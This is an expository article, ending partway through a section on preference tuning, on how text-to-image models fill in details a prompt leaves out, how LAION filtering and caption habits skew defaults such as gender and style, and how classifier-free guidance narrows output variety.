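# Training-data bias in text-to-image models used for creative work, and what reference images change

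## How a text-to-image model fills in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Google's Imagen and the image models in ChatGPT. Designers and illustrators use them to try out ideas, as do many people with no design training. By November 2026, users of OpenAI's tools alone were making 4 billion pictures a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

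A text-to-image model has to fill in every visible detail that the prompt leaves out. Someone who types "an office chair" gets a chair with a particular base, viewpoint and lighting, none of which they specified. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures, and the missing details tend to follow whatever was common in those collections. For example, doctors tend to appear light-skinned, and cookies tend to be round. A designer who works from such pictures may carry these features into a design without noticing. Many current tools also accept a reference image, a picture that the user supplies to steer the result, which determines some of the unspecified details but not others.

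### From prompt to picture

Most of the models that researchers have studied closely are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from a random pattern, step by step. The process begins with the text encoder, the part of the system that turns the prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, name CLIP and T5 as typical encoders. Developers train these beforehand on internet-scale data and often leave them unchanged afterwards. Newer systems put a large language model in the same place. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write that arrangement in two lines:

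e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s is the developer's standing instruction to the language model, e is the resulting numbers, ε is random noise and x is the picture. Two runs of the same prompt give different pictures because ε differs.

Developers train an image generator by adding noise to clean pictures and adjusting its network until it guesses the clean pictures well. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, describes each guess as an estimate of the average of the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. When the picture is almost all noise, a vast number of clean pictures fit it equally well, and their average is a blur. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise, moves a little way towards the network's guess, lowers the noise level and repeats. Each pass narrows the range of pictures that still fit. Many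 systems work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

Coarse features settle before fine ones. Khilar measured this on small models that generate 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, without a prompt. Khilar paused 320 half-finished pictures at 12 noise levels, restarted each one 12 times from every pause and counted what came out. The choice between vehicle and animal settled earlier than the choice among animals, at about twice the noise level.

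Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, found a similar order in a full-sized model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal activity partway through generation. Among features that the prompt had left open, layout, lighting and viewpoint were already largely readable at step 6 of 28, while textures, clothing and colours became much more readable later. The generator may already have settled a feature that the language model could not yet read at step 6, so the evidence that some features are settled early is stronger than the evidence that others are settled late.

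*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that the early steps of generation set an image's layout and overall shape, and later steps cannot revise them, even where they conflict with the prompt. For example, given "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the early steps produce a night scene with a moon. The model probably also sets the camera angle on a chair in these early steps, well before the upholstery.

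Some newer systems take text and pictures in one input and can produce either. *InternVL-U* (2026) sorts these unified multimodal models into two broad families. One treats a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens and produces it token by token, as a language model produces text. The other couples a language model to a diffusion generator. Commercial tools also accept pictures along with words. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes sketches and reference photos as starting points. The architecture matters less to the problem of gaps than one might expect, because a token-by-token model also draws from a probability distribution, and its pictures have to show some value for each feature the user left open.

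### Why every prompt is underspecified

An underspecified prompt leaves open features that the picture must nevertheless show, such as a person's age or the camera angle. Every prompt does this to some extent. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" leaves open what counts as breakfast and what counts as a pet, both of which depend on the culture. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting tool without naming one. For "a man counting money in a car", the look of the banknotes and the side of the steering wheel depend on the country, which the prompt doesn't mention. Prompts like these also leave open the style, the lens, the depth of focus, the height of the camera and the direction in which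 a person faces. A longer prompt can specify more of these features, but never all of them. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) describes the task as depicting what the prompt mentions while filling in aspects that "must be made concrete".

Hutchinson and colleagues see two ways to respond to a prompt that leaves details out. The system can make a vague picture, such as one that shows a boss as a stick figure or facing away from the viewer. Or it can return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, with many different people as the boss. They think the second is generally more workable in tools that can show several pictures at once, though it raises the awkward question of which possibilities to cover.

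Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, are stricter and count unrequested objects, attributes and relations as hallucinations. Their examples include a wedding cake that is always white and tiered, and a man who walks a dog on a leash when the prompt mentioned only a man and a dog. Taken literally, the definition means that every picture contains hallucinations, since a cake has to have some colour whether or not the prompt specifies one. The examples are more persuasive than the definition because they concern details that recur across images. It takes many images, such as a hundred white cakes out of a hundred, to show a model's tendency, and describing that tendency requires probabilities.

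### The gap as a probability

Let c be the prompt, x the picture and a a feature that the prompt does not mention, which can take several values. Then

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c)

where the sum runs over the values of a. The first factor, p(a | c), is how often the model gives the feature that value under this prompt. The second, p(x | a, c), is the spread of pictures that share the value. The equation is an identity of probability theory and holds for any model, whatever happens inside it. A default is the value with the largest p(a | c). The figures in the following table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

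| Prompt | Open feature | Default | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an office chair" | viewpoint | three-quarter view from the front, 0.85 | side 0.08, straight front 0.05, behind 0.02 |
| "an office chair" | base | five-star base on castors, 0.95 | four legs 0.03, cantilever 0.02 |
| "an office chair" | armrests | present, 0.80 | absent 0.20 |
| "a doctor" | gender | man, 0.75 | woman 0.25 |
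| "a doctor" | skin tone | light, 0.70 | medium 0.22, dark 0.08 |
| "a doctor" | setting | hospital or clinic, 0.90 | elsewhere 0.10 |

If the three features of the chair vary independently, about 65 in 100 pictures will have all three defaults (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.80). Only about one in 3,000 will show a cantilever chair without armrests from the side (0.08 × 0.02 × 0.20), so a designer who asks for twenty pictures of a chair will almost certainly not get one.

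The model may still draw that chair well on request. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests the difference between what a model draws by default and what it can draw when asked. One model it tested drew refrigerators in few colours when given a plain prompt, but in many when the prompt named the colour. In the formula, naming a colour moves it from the sum into c.

It is a bad assumption that people's features vary independently. If gender and skin tone did so in the table, dark-skinned women would make up 2 in 100 of the doctors. If nearly all the dark-skinned doctors were men, the share would be close to zero, but a reader couldn't tell that from either row. Specifying one feature in a prompt can also shift the probabilities of others. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although the prompt mentioned neither skin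 nor hair.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied where in the network these gaps get filled. They generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them by gender, age and race, and looked for the layers whose activity best predicted the label. Layers in which parts of the picture exchange information with one another were better predictors than layers that bring in the prompt, which makes sense for features the prompt doesn't specify.

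Researchers can estimate p(a | c) without looking inside the network, by generating many pictures and labelling them. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, wrote six prompts for each of 100 everyday concepts, generated 100 pictures per prompt, and had a vision-language model answer questions such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" Its answers matched those of the majority of human labellers on about 90% of a sample. *GRADE* uses the term "default behavior" only when one value appears at least 80% of the time. In its best-known example, 98% of the cookies were round.

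They also score variety by normalised entropy, which is 0 when every picture shows the same value and 1 when all values are equally frequent. The invented chair scores 0.41 for viewpoint, 0.21 for base and 0.72 for armrests. The armrests reach the 80% threshold despite their high score, so high entropy does not rule out a strong default.

### Defaults, stereotypes, amplification and low variety

People often use "bias" to mean several different things, including defaults and stereotypes. A default is what a model produces most often when the prompt leaves out a detail, such as the castors on a chair. The term describes frequency and implies no judgement. A stereotype is a default that ties a social group to a role, trait or setting. For example, Smith and colleagues describe a model that produced people with dark skin for the prompt "a person stealing", although the prompt didn't mention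 appearance. A five-star chair base is not a stereotype, however often the model repeats it, because it doesn't involve a social group.

Bias amplification is a skew in a model's output that is larger than the matching skew in its training data, so detecting it requires comparing the two. If 75% of the doctors in the training pictures were men, a model that draws men 75% of the time has not amplified the skew, though its default may well be a stereotype. Amplification can also be harmless, as when 90% of the cookies in the training pictures are round and the model draws 98% of them round.

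Low variety means sameness across a whole set of pictures, and it and stereotyping can each occur without the other. Pictures of "a nurse" might vary widely in age, skin tone, ward and camera angle but show a woman every time. Pictures of cookies might all show a tray of identical round ones without stereotyping anyone. Fixing one problem may therefore leave the other in place.

The term "default" has no settled meaning. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) uses "default images" for near-identical pictures that Midjourney returns for many unrelated prompts, whereas a default in the formula is relative to one prompt.

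### Measured against what?

A skew is a distance from something, and the verdict on a model can turn on the choice of that something. The training data are one candidate. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Stable Diffusion drew engineers who were 10% women, while the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption showed 25%. That gives A = 40 − 25 = 15 points.

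But captions often mention a person's gender, and they do so more often when the gender is unusual for the job. Among mechanics, 68% of the women had such a caption, against 30% of the men. The test prompts never mentioned gender. Among engineers whose captions also left it out, only about 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. Amplification (A) therefore falls to zero for engineers, although about nine in ten of those generated are still men. Smith and colleagues cite the drop from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification, but leave out that it disappears when captions that mention gender are excluded. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions that resembled the prompts and contained no gender words, average amplification over 62 occupations fell from 12.6 points to 4.4.

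Generated images can also be compared with population statistics. Smith and colleagues report an audit in which the images for only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the actual US workforce. The result depends on whether the images are compared with the population of the United States or of the world. The comparison also requires matching skin tone to race or ethnicity, because labour statistics usually record race or ethnicity and a picture shows only skin tone.

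Giving each value an equal share of the images requires no statistics, but the shares depend on how many values are listed. Each skin-tone group gets a third of the images if the list has three groups, but a sixth if it has six. For someattributes, such as the base of an office chair, it is hard to see why anyone would want equal shares.

The remaining standard is the user's intention. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) have the user declare a target instead of naming a correct one themselves. They score a set of pictures by Σ(p − q)², where p is the observed share of each group and q the declared share. The invented doctors had skin tones of 0.70 light, 0.22 medium and 0.08 dark. Against equal shares, their error is 0.21. Against an imaginary workforce of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the same pictures have an error of 0.016, which many people would accept. For an illustrator who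 wants the staff of a clinic in Lagos and declares 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, the error is 1.15. For chairs and cookies, the user's intention is usually the only standard that makes sense, and it varies with the job. A catalogue may need forty matching views, while a search for new ideas needs varied ones.

### Defaults and design fixation

Design fixation is a designer's adherence to known ideas or examples, which narrows the range of solutions the designer explores. Designers are typically unaware of it. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that attributes it to an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions.

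Chen and colleagues also apply the term "fixation" to the models themselves, arguing that training data restrict a model's output much as familiar examples restrict a person's. The two are alike in this respect, but studying them requires different evidence. A model's default is a property of a probability distribution, and anyone can estimate it by counting pictures. Fixation is a property of a person's thinking, and it shows up in what that person then designs. One designer can fixate on a single picture from a highly varied model, while another can look at forty identical chairs and draw something unlike any of them. Only experiments with designers can establish whether a change in p(a | c) changes what they draw.

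## How training captions and pictures become associations in the model

A model's defaults begin with the pictures its developers collected and the text that happened to accompany them. The best-documented collections come from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on these datasets, so most of the evidence on how training data shape a model's defaults concerns those versions.

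### From web page to training pair

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched the code of web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive, for images with alt text, the short description that screen readers read aloud and that browsers show when an image fails to load. Each image and its alt text became a candidate training pair. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, point out that many website owners write alt text to attract search engines. On the home pages of the million most popular sites, about 11% of images with alt text have uninformative text, such as "text" or "blank". Even informative captions are often terse. For example, a search of LAION-5B for an armchair that looks like an apple returns a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair".

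Schuhmann and colleagues dropped pairs with very short texts or very small images, then checked the rest with CLIP, which turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of the lists measures how well the picture and text match. They kept English pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28 and other pairs with at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion had English text and 2.26 billion had text in other languages. The rest had text whose language could not be identified, often the name of a product or place. The earlier *LAION-400M* (2021) used a stricter threshold of 0.3 and contains about 413 million pairs.

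Duplicate images also affect the mix of training data. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B. Unless developers remove them, a product photograph that appears on fifty shopping sites counts fifty times in training.

### What the filters keep

CLIP learned from English captions, so keeping only the pairs with high CLIP similarity favours English. Hong and colleagues repeated this filtering step on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a web collection assembled much as LAION was, and kept the best-matching 30%. Of the English texts, 48% passed, which raised English from 35.5% of the texts before filtering to roughly 57% after it (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30). Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next-highest pass rates.

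The filter also increased the share of men. Among pictures with a single face, software that guesses gender from faces found 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, which means the share of men rose from about 59% to 62%. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger fraction of a group that was already smaller. Captions that combined "technology" or "career" with words for men passed more often than captions that combined them with words for women, and the reverse was true for "queen". These results don't prove that CLIP would score two otherwise identical pairs differently, because, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, sites that show some groups may write better alt text.

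Some developers also filter training pictures by predicted beauty. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores each picture from 1 to 10 based on how much it predicts people would like it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where those scores came from. About 60% of the pictures used to train the predictor were entries in an English-language online photography contest, rated by its members. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by a small group of enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder chose how to combine the sources largely by his own taste.

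The LAION-Aesthetics Dataset contains only pictures with English captions and a beauty score of at least 4.5, about 1.2 billion of them. A stricter subset, with scores of 6.5 or more, has about 625,000. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning women were more common in the strict subset than expected by chance, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. For gender, the beauty filter therefore seems to have the opposite effect to the CLIP filter, though Taylor and colleagues counted words in captions and Hong and colleagues counted faces.

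The effect on style is easier to see. When Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more. The predictor scored 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of realistic city scenes, at 6.5 or more, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. In a small random sample from three collections, every picture above 6.5 showed a landscape, a city or people, while half of those below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. A strict beauty filter would therefore discard many plain pictures of objects, even though people use these models to design objects.

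How much this filtering affects a model depends on the threshold and on how long the model trains on the filtered pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for longer on LAION-Aesthetics than version 1.4, yet Seshadri and colleagues measured almost the same amplification of gender skew in both, 12.1 points against 12.6. The extra training seems to have changed gender defaults little. It may have changed style more, but they did not measure that.

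### How a word acquires a look

During training, the generator receives a noisy picture and its caption, encoded as numbers. When noise hides nearly everything, the caption is the main clue, so the network makes the smallest errors by leaning towards whatever usually appeared with that caption in the training data.

Let N(w) be the number of training pictures with caption w, and N(a, w) the number of those that show feature a. A generator that fitted its data perfectly would give

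p(a | w) = N(a, w) / N(w)

Training does not separate the features that make someone a mechanic from those that mechanics in photographs happen to share, so overalls, a beard and a dim garage all become associated with the word "mechanic" in the same way. Most real captions are nearly unique, so the network has to generalise from other captions that the text encoder represents with similar numbers.

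The encoder also learns associations from its own training data. OpenAI trained the original CLIP to place matching pictures and texts close together and mismatched ones far apart, using 400 million pairs that it has not released. An association between "engineer" and male faces could enter Stable Diffusion through the encoder, the generator's own training, or both, so Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the two sources.

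### Who appears in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in an entire dataset of this size. They used the 376 million pairs whose images they could still download in September 2022. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. They discarded boxes with sides shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably matched human judgements. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures. A human annotator checked 200 pictures and found the boxes fully correct in 82.5% of them.

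To label gender, they had three vision-language models sort a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed or unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes, and the three models agreed on nearly all of these. They then trained a smaller classifier on the 100,000 boxes and used it to label the whole dataset. For race and ethnicity, they first searched the captions for country names and other terms linked to seven groups, then followed the same procedure.

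The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out boxes and the race classifier on 87.4%. These scores are probably too high, because the held-out boxes were also limited to easy cases on which the three models agreed. Girrbach and colleagues therefore had two people independently label 648 pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For race, kappa was 0.64 between the classifier and the humans and 0.65 between the two humans. The classifier is thus about as reliable as a second person, but people often disagree about race from a photograph, and all the labels describe how someone looks to others.

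About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next-largest group, Black people. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people made up over half of those with a race label.

The overall lead of men is modest. Women are about 45% of the people whose gender the classifier identified, and a model that copied that ratio for every prompt would draw far more women engineers than the 10% that Stable Diffusion produced. The stronger skews come from particular words. Girrbach and colleagues collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and computed, for each group,

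Δ = (share among crime-word pictures / share in the whole dataset) − 1

The share of men was 57% above its baseline, the share of Black people was 51% above, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% above, or about triple. The shares of White and East Asian people were 22% below. A caption describes the whole picture, so some of these people may be police officers, lawyers or victims. A model trained on such pairs can still learn the association, because the word and the face appear together.

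The topics associated with people also vary by group. Girrbach and colleagues generated a description of each person and looked for topics that were unusually common in each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, anime and comics for East Asian people of both genders, and pregnancy and flowers for White women.

### From counts to bias

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether counts in the data predict what models do. They used two lists of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions, 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. For each word c they computed two numbers:

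D(c) = the share of women among LAION-400M pictures that have c in the caption and show only women or only men

M(c) = the share of women among Stable Diffusion's pictures for "A picture of a c"

For M(c) they counted only pictures of exactly one person with an identifiable gender. They generated up to 500 pictures per word to obtain 100 of these. They then fitted a straight line across the words,

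M(c) = α + β · D(c) + error

and calculated R², the fraction of the variation in M that the line accounts for. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. CLIP produces no pictures, so they measured how much closer each word lay to photographs of women than to photographs of men. For the longer word list, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the photographs, and was highest when these came from LAION-400M itself.

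Girrbach and colleagues say that the training data explain 60–70% of gender bias, but this figure is an R², which concerns differences between words. Suppose three words have women in 30%, 50% and 70% of their training pictures, and a model draws women 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The line fits perfectly and R² is 1, although the model has doubled both skews. A model that drew 20 points fewer women for every one of those words would also have an R² of 1. R² can therefore be high even when a model greatly amplifies the skews in its data, and it does not mean that the data cause 60–70% of the skew for any particular word.

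The other 30–40% of the variation has several possible sources. Girrbach and colleagues suggest choices made during training and indirect links, where a word rarely appears with men but often appears beside another word that appears with men. Labelling errors presumably contribute too, as does the difference between datasets, since Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B and the counts come from LAION-400M. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points, so nonlinearity seems to explain little of the remainder.

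A correlation across words is also much weaker evidence than a retraining experiment. The share of women among LAION's nurses correlates with their share in hospitals, in stock photography and probably in the unreleased data behind CLIP, and any of these could help produce the correlation. An experiment would train two models that differ only in the share of women for "mechanic" in their training data, then check whether M differed by β times that difference. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes the bias as "linearly explained" by the counts in its ICLR 2026 abstract. In the full paper, Girrbach and colleagues write that a linear fit "predicts" it, which is the safer word. They leave tests with rebalanced data to future work, and their results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

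Even so, most of the skew probably comes from the training data. Stable Diffusion learned about mechanics only from its training pictures and a text encoder that was itself trained on captioned pictures.

### Captions that mention the unusual

Seshadri and colleagues found that a model can reproduce its training data faithfully and still draw fewer women than the data contain, because captions mention gender mainly where it is unusual.

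A hypothetical training set has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of women and 800 of men. Its captions state gender at the real rates given earlier, 68% for the women and 30% for the men.

| Training pictures | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mechanics | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Caption states gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Caption does not state gender | 64 | 560 | 10% |

The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions in the bottom row, so a model that copies its data will draw about 10% women. Measured against all the mechanics, that looks like 10 points of amplification (40 − 30). Measured against the bottom row, there is none. In general, if w is the share of women in the pictures, and s_f and s_m are the rates at which captions state the gender of women and men, the share of women among captions without gender is

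w(1 − s_f) / [w(1 − s_f) + (1 − w)(1 − s_m)]

This equals w only when the two rates are the same (or when everyone in the pictures has the same gender). The real figures for engineers fit the pattern. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated gender and 10% of the others. These shares give the overall 25% if about half the captions stated gender.

Training captions differ from the prompts in more than gender words. Captions with "president" include the presidents of companies and associations, whereas the model generates national leaders for "a photo of the face of a president". Removing captions that stated gender lowered average amplification from 12.6 points to 8.7. Choosing instead the captions closest in wording to the prompts, without removing any gender words, lowered it to 6.8. Doing both gave the 4.4 points reported earlier. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training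 captions themselves as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.7 points, or 2.1 for captions without gender words.

The model reproduced its data closely when the prompts were worded like the data. After both corrections, however, the remaining difference between data and output was 1.1 points for prompts that asked for "a photo of the face of" someone in an occupation and 8.7 points for those that asked for "a portrait photo of" them. The reason isn't fully understood. The averages also leave out occupations whose skew reversed direction between the training data and the output.

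The same effect should apply to objects. If people write "square cookie" more readily than "round cookie", the cookies in pictures captioned only "cookie" will be round more often than cookies in general. That would also fit the refrigerators in *DIMCIM*, which varied in colour mainly when the prompt named one. Seshadri and colleagues tested only gender, so this is a guess, but it would explain why a model that can generate many versions of an object still defaults to the plain one.

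Part of the dispute is about what "amplification" means. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, accept the correction for captions but note that some amplification remains after it. They measure amplification against the training data, whereas *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) and *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) use the word for departures from labour statistics. Those departures reflect the combined effect of the data and the model.

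The choice of baseline can lead developers to different remedies. If a model is copying captions that leave out gender, developers need to change the captions or the pictures. If the skew arises during generation, they can change the generation settings. Roos and colleagues found that generation can also cause skew. They trained small models on datasets with a known skew, then made the output more or less skewed than the data by changing only the sampling settings.

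### Undisclosed, rewritten and rebalanced data

Current commercial models are much harder to study in this way. Taylor and colleagues report that Stability AI describes the data behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". OpenAI has not released details of DALL-E's training pictures, according to *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025). Without the captions and pictures, outsiders cannot compute D(c) or check for amplification. They can still count outputs. Gupta and Brown (2026) did this for four generations of Stable Diffusion in *Newer Is Not Fairer* and found that men made up 77%, 77%, 81% and 70% of the people drawn for 20 occupations. The counts alone cannot show whether the pictures, the captions or later tuning caused the changes.

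One publicly documented change is the use of machine-written captions in place of alt text. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) made an early case for it, and *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) concludes that models trained on such captions follow prompts substantially better than models trained on scraped text. *i1* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a vision-language model to write five captions per picture. It crops each picture first, so that no caption describes an object outside the frame. These papers evaluate captions mainly by the resulting models' performance, and contain little about what the models draw when a prompt leaves something out.

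Under the formula for mechanics, a captioning model that stated gender equally often for women and men would make s_f equal to s_m, and the share of women drawn for "a photo of a mechanic" would rise from 10% to 20%. Seshadri and colleagues make the related suggestion that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might reduce amplification. But if the captioning model always stated gender, no training caption would omit it, and the response to a short prompt that did would depend on how the network generalised. Using several captions per picture might avoid this if some were short enough to leave gender out. The captioning model might also add its own stereotypes, for example by describing a man in a white coat as a doctor and a woman in the same coat as a nurse.

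Rebalancing changes the pictures used in training or how often each one appears. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) describes rebalancing and fine-tuning as effective, but both require access to the training data or the model's parameters, which users of closed models don't have. Developers who have access would also need to look at the captions. If the imaginary mechanics were 500 women and 500 men, and the captioning habits stayed the same, women would still make up only 31% of the pictures whose captions leave out gender. For women to make up half of those pictures, about 69% of all the mechanics in the training data would have to be women.

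## How guidance, preference tuning and prompt rewriting narrow the output

Even a model that had learned its training data perfectly would not produce pictures in the same proportions, because of the steps developers add after basic training. Nearly all diffusion systems use guidance, a sampling setting that pushes the picture to match the prompt more strongly. Many developers also tune the model towards pictures that people rate highly, and newer systems have a language model rewrite the prompt first. These steps noticeably improve the pictures, but they can also make common kinds of picture even more common.

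### Guidance

At each step of generation, the network estimates the noise in the half-finished picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to do this both with a description of the picture (in their case a class label) and with an empty token in its place. A text-to-image system with guidance computes both estimates and combines them:

e = e(x, no prompt) + w [e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)]

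Here x is the half-finished picture, e is an estimate of the noise in it, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the unprompted estimates cancel, leaving only the prompted one. At w = 5 the system multiplies the difference the prompt makes by five. Some papers use a scale that is 0 where w = 1, so a guidance scale of 4 in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) means w = 5 here.

The formula has an idealised reading in terms of probabilities. A noise estimate also shows, up to a known factor, which small changes would make the picture more probable. The bracket therefore corresponds to the difference between log p(x | c) and log p(x), where c is the prompt, and by Bayes' rule

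log p(x | c) − log p(x) = log p(c | x) − log p(c)

The last term is the same for every picture. What remains is p(c | x), the probability that a given picture would have this prompt as its description. Multiplying the bracket by w raises that probability to the power w, so an ideal system would draw each picture with a probability proportional to

p(x) · p(c | x)^w

Suppose two types of chair are equally common in pictures. A picture of the first type is described as "an office chair" with probability 0.9, and a picture of the second type with probability 0.6. Without guidance (w = 1), the model draws them in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, a 60/40 split. At w = 5 the ratio is 0.9⁵ to 0.6⁵, or about 0.590 to 0.078, a split of 88/12. At w = 7.5 the split is 95/5. A designer generating ten chairs would expect four of the second type without guidance and about one at w = 5.

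Guidance applies the exponent only to how well a picture fits the prompt. If the first type were four times as common but both fitted the prompt equally well, the split would stay at 80/20 however high the guidance. A rarer type can overtake a more common one if it fits the prompt better. If the better-fitting chair made up 30% of the pictures, its share would rise from 39% at w = 1 to 76% at w = 5. Guidance therefore favours what is typical of the prompt, which is often but not always the most common type.

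Under this formula, guidance amplifies the effect of captions that mention gender mainly where it is unusual. In the previous section's imaginary example, 32% of the pictures of female mechanics and 70% of the pictures of male mechanics had captions that left gender out. Those rates are p(c | x) for the prompt "a mechanic". Women would make up 10% of the output at w = 1 but only 0.5% at w = 5. The gender balance in Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers, which were presumably generated with guidance at an ordinary setting, stayed close to that of the training pictures whose captions left gender out. The idealised formula therefore evidently exaggerates the effect, at least for gender.

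### Why real samplers depart from the formula

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that guidance does not produce exactly the idealised distribution with either of two standard sampling procedures, DDPM and DDIM. This is because the network's estimates concern noisy pictures, and sharpening a distribution of noisy pictures gives a different result from sharpening the distribution of clean pictures and then adding noise.

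The effect of guidance depends on when it acts. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, modelled the pictures for one prompt as several clusters of different sizes. In the early steps, noise hides the clusters, and guidance pulls every picture towards the clusters' weighted average, which lies closest to the largest cluster. Later the clusters separate and each picture moves towards one of them. Guidance has little influence on which one, but by then few pictures can still reach a small cluster. In the last steps, guidance pulls the pictures within each cluster closer together.

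Jin and colleagues' experiments on large models supported this account. Strong guidance in the early steps reduced overall variety, and very strong guidance in the late steps made fine details nearly identical. For chairs, the early effect would probably remove unusual bases, and the late effect would probably reduce the variation in fabric. They also found that changing the guidance strength during generation improved both quality and variety, so some of the loss comes from applying the same strength throughout.

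Guidance can also make an even split uneven. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, chose prompts whose pictures divided almost equally between two versions at a guidance strength of w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated pictures with FLUX-Klein-9B from the same 512 starting noises at each guidance strength and used a vision-language model to sort them by version. As w rose, one version took a larger share of the pictures. The model drew that same version when they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise, which left almost nothing about the layout to chance.

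Under the idealised formula, two versions that are equally common and fit the prompt equally well would remain equally common. The drift towards a central picture is therefore an additional source of sameness, and it may affect viewpoint and composition, which hardly alter the fit when the prompt doesn't mention them. However, Pfrommer and colleagues derived a limit on how far the pictures can concentrate, and in their experiments both versions still appeared even at high guidance. Their derivation treats unprompted pictures as one broad cloud with the same spread as each cluster of prompted ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

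Users can turn guidance down in many open models, but the pictures then usually follow the prompt less closely and often look worse. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 at guidance settings from 3.5 to 7.5. Variety fell as guidance rose, as measured by both recall (how much of the range of real pictures the generated ones cover) and the Vendi score (an estimate of how many effectively different pictures a set contains). Choosing better starting noise raised variety at every setting.

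### Preference tuning

Preference tuning begins with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a picture for a given prompt. HPS-v2.1 and PickScore are common examples. In a family of methods called GRPO, the generator generates a group of pictures for one prompt and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes the pictures that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

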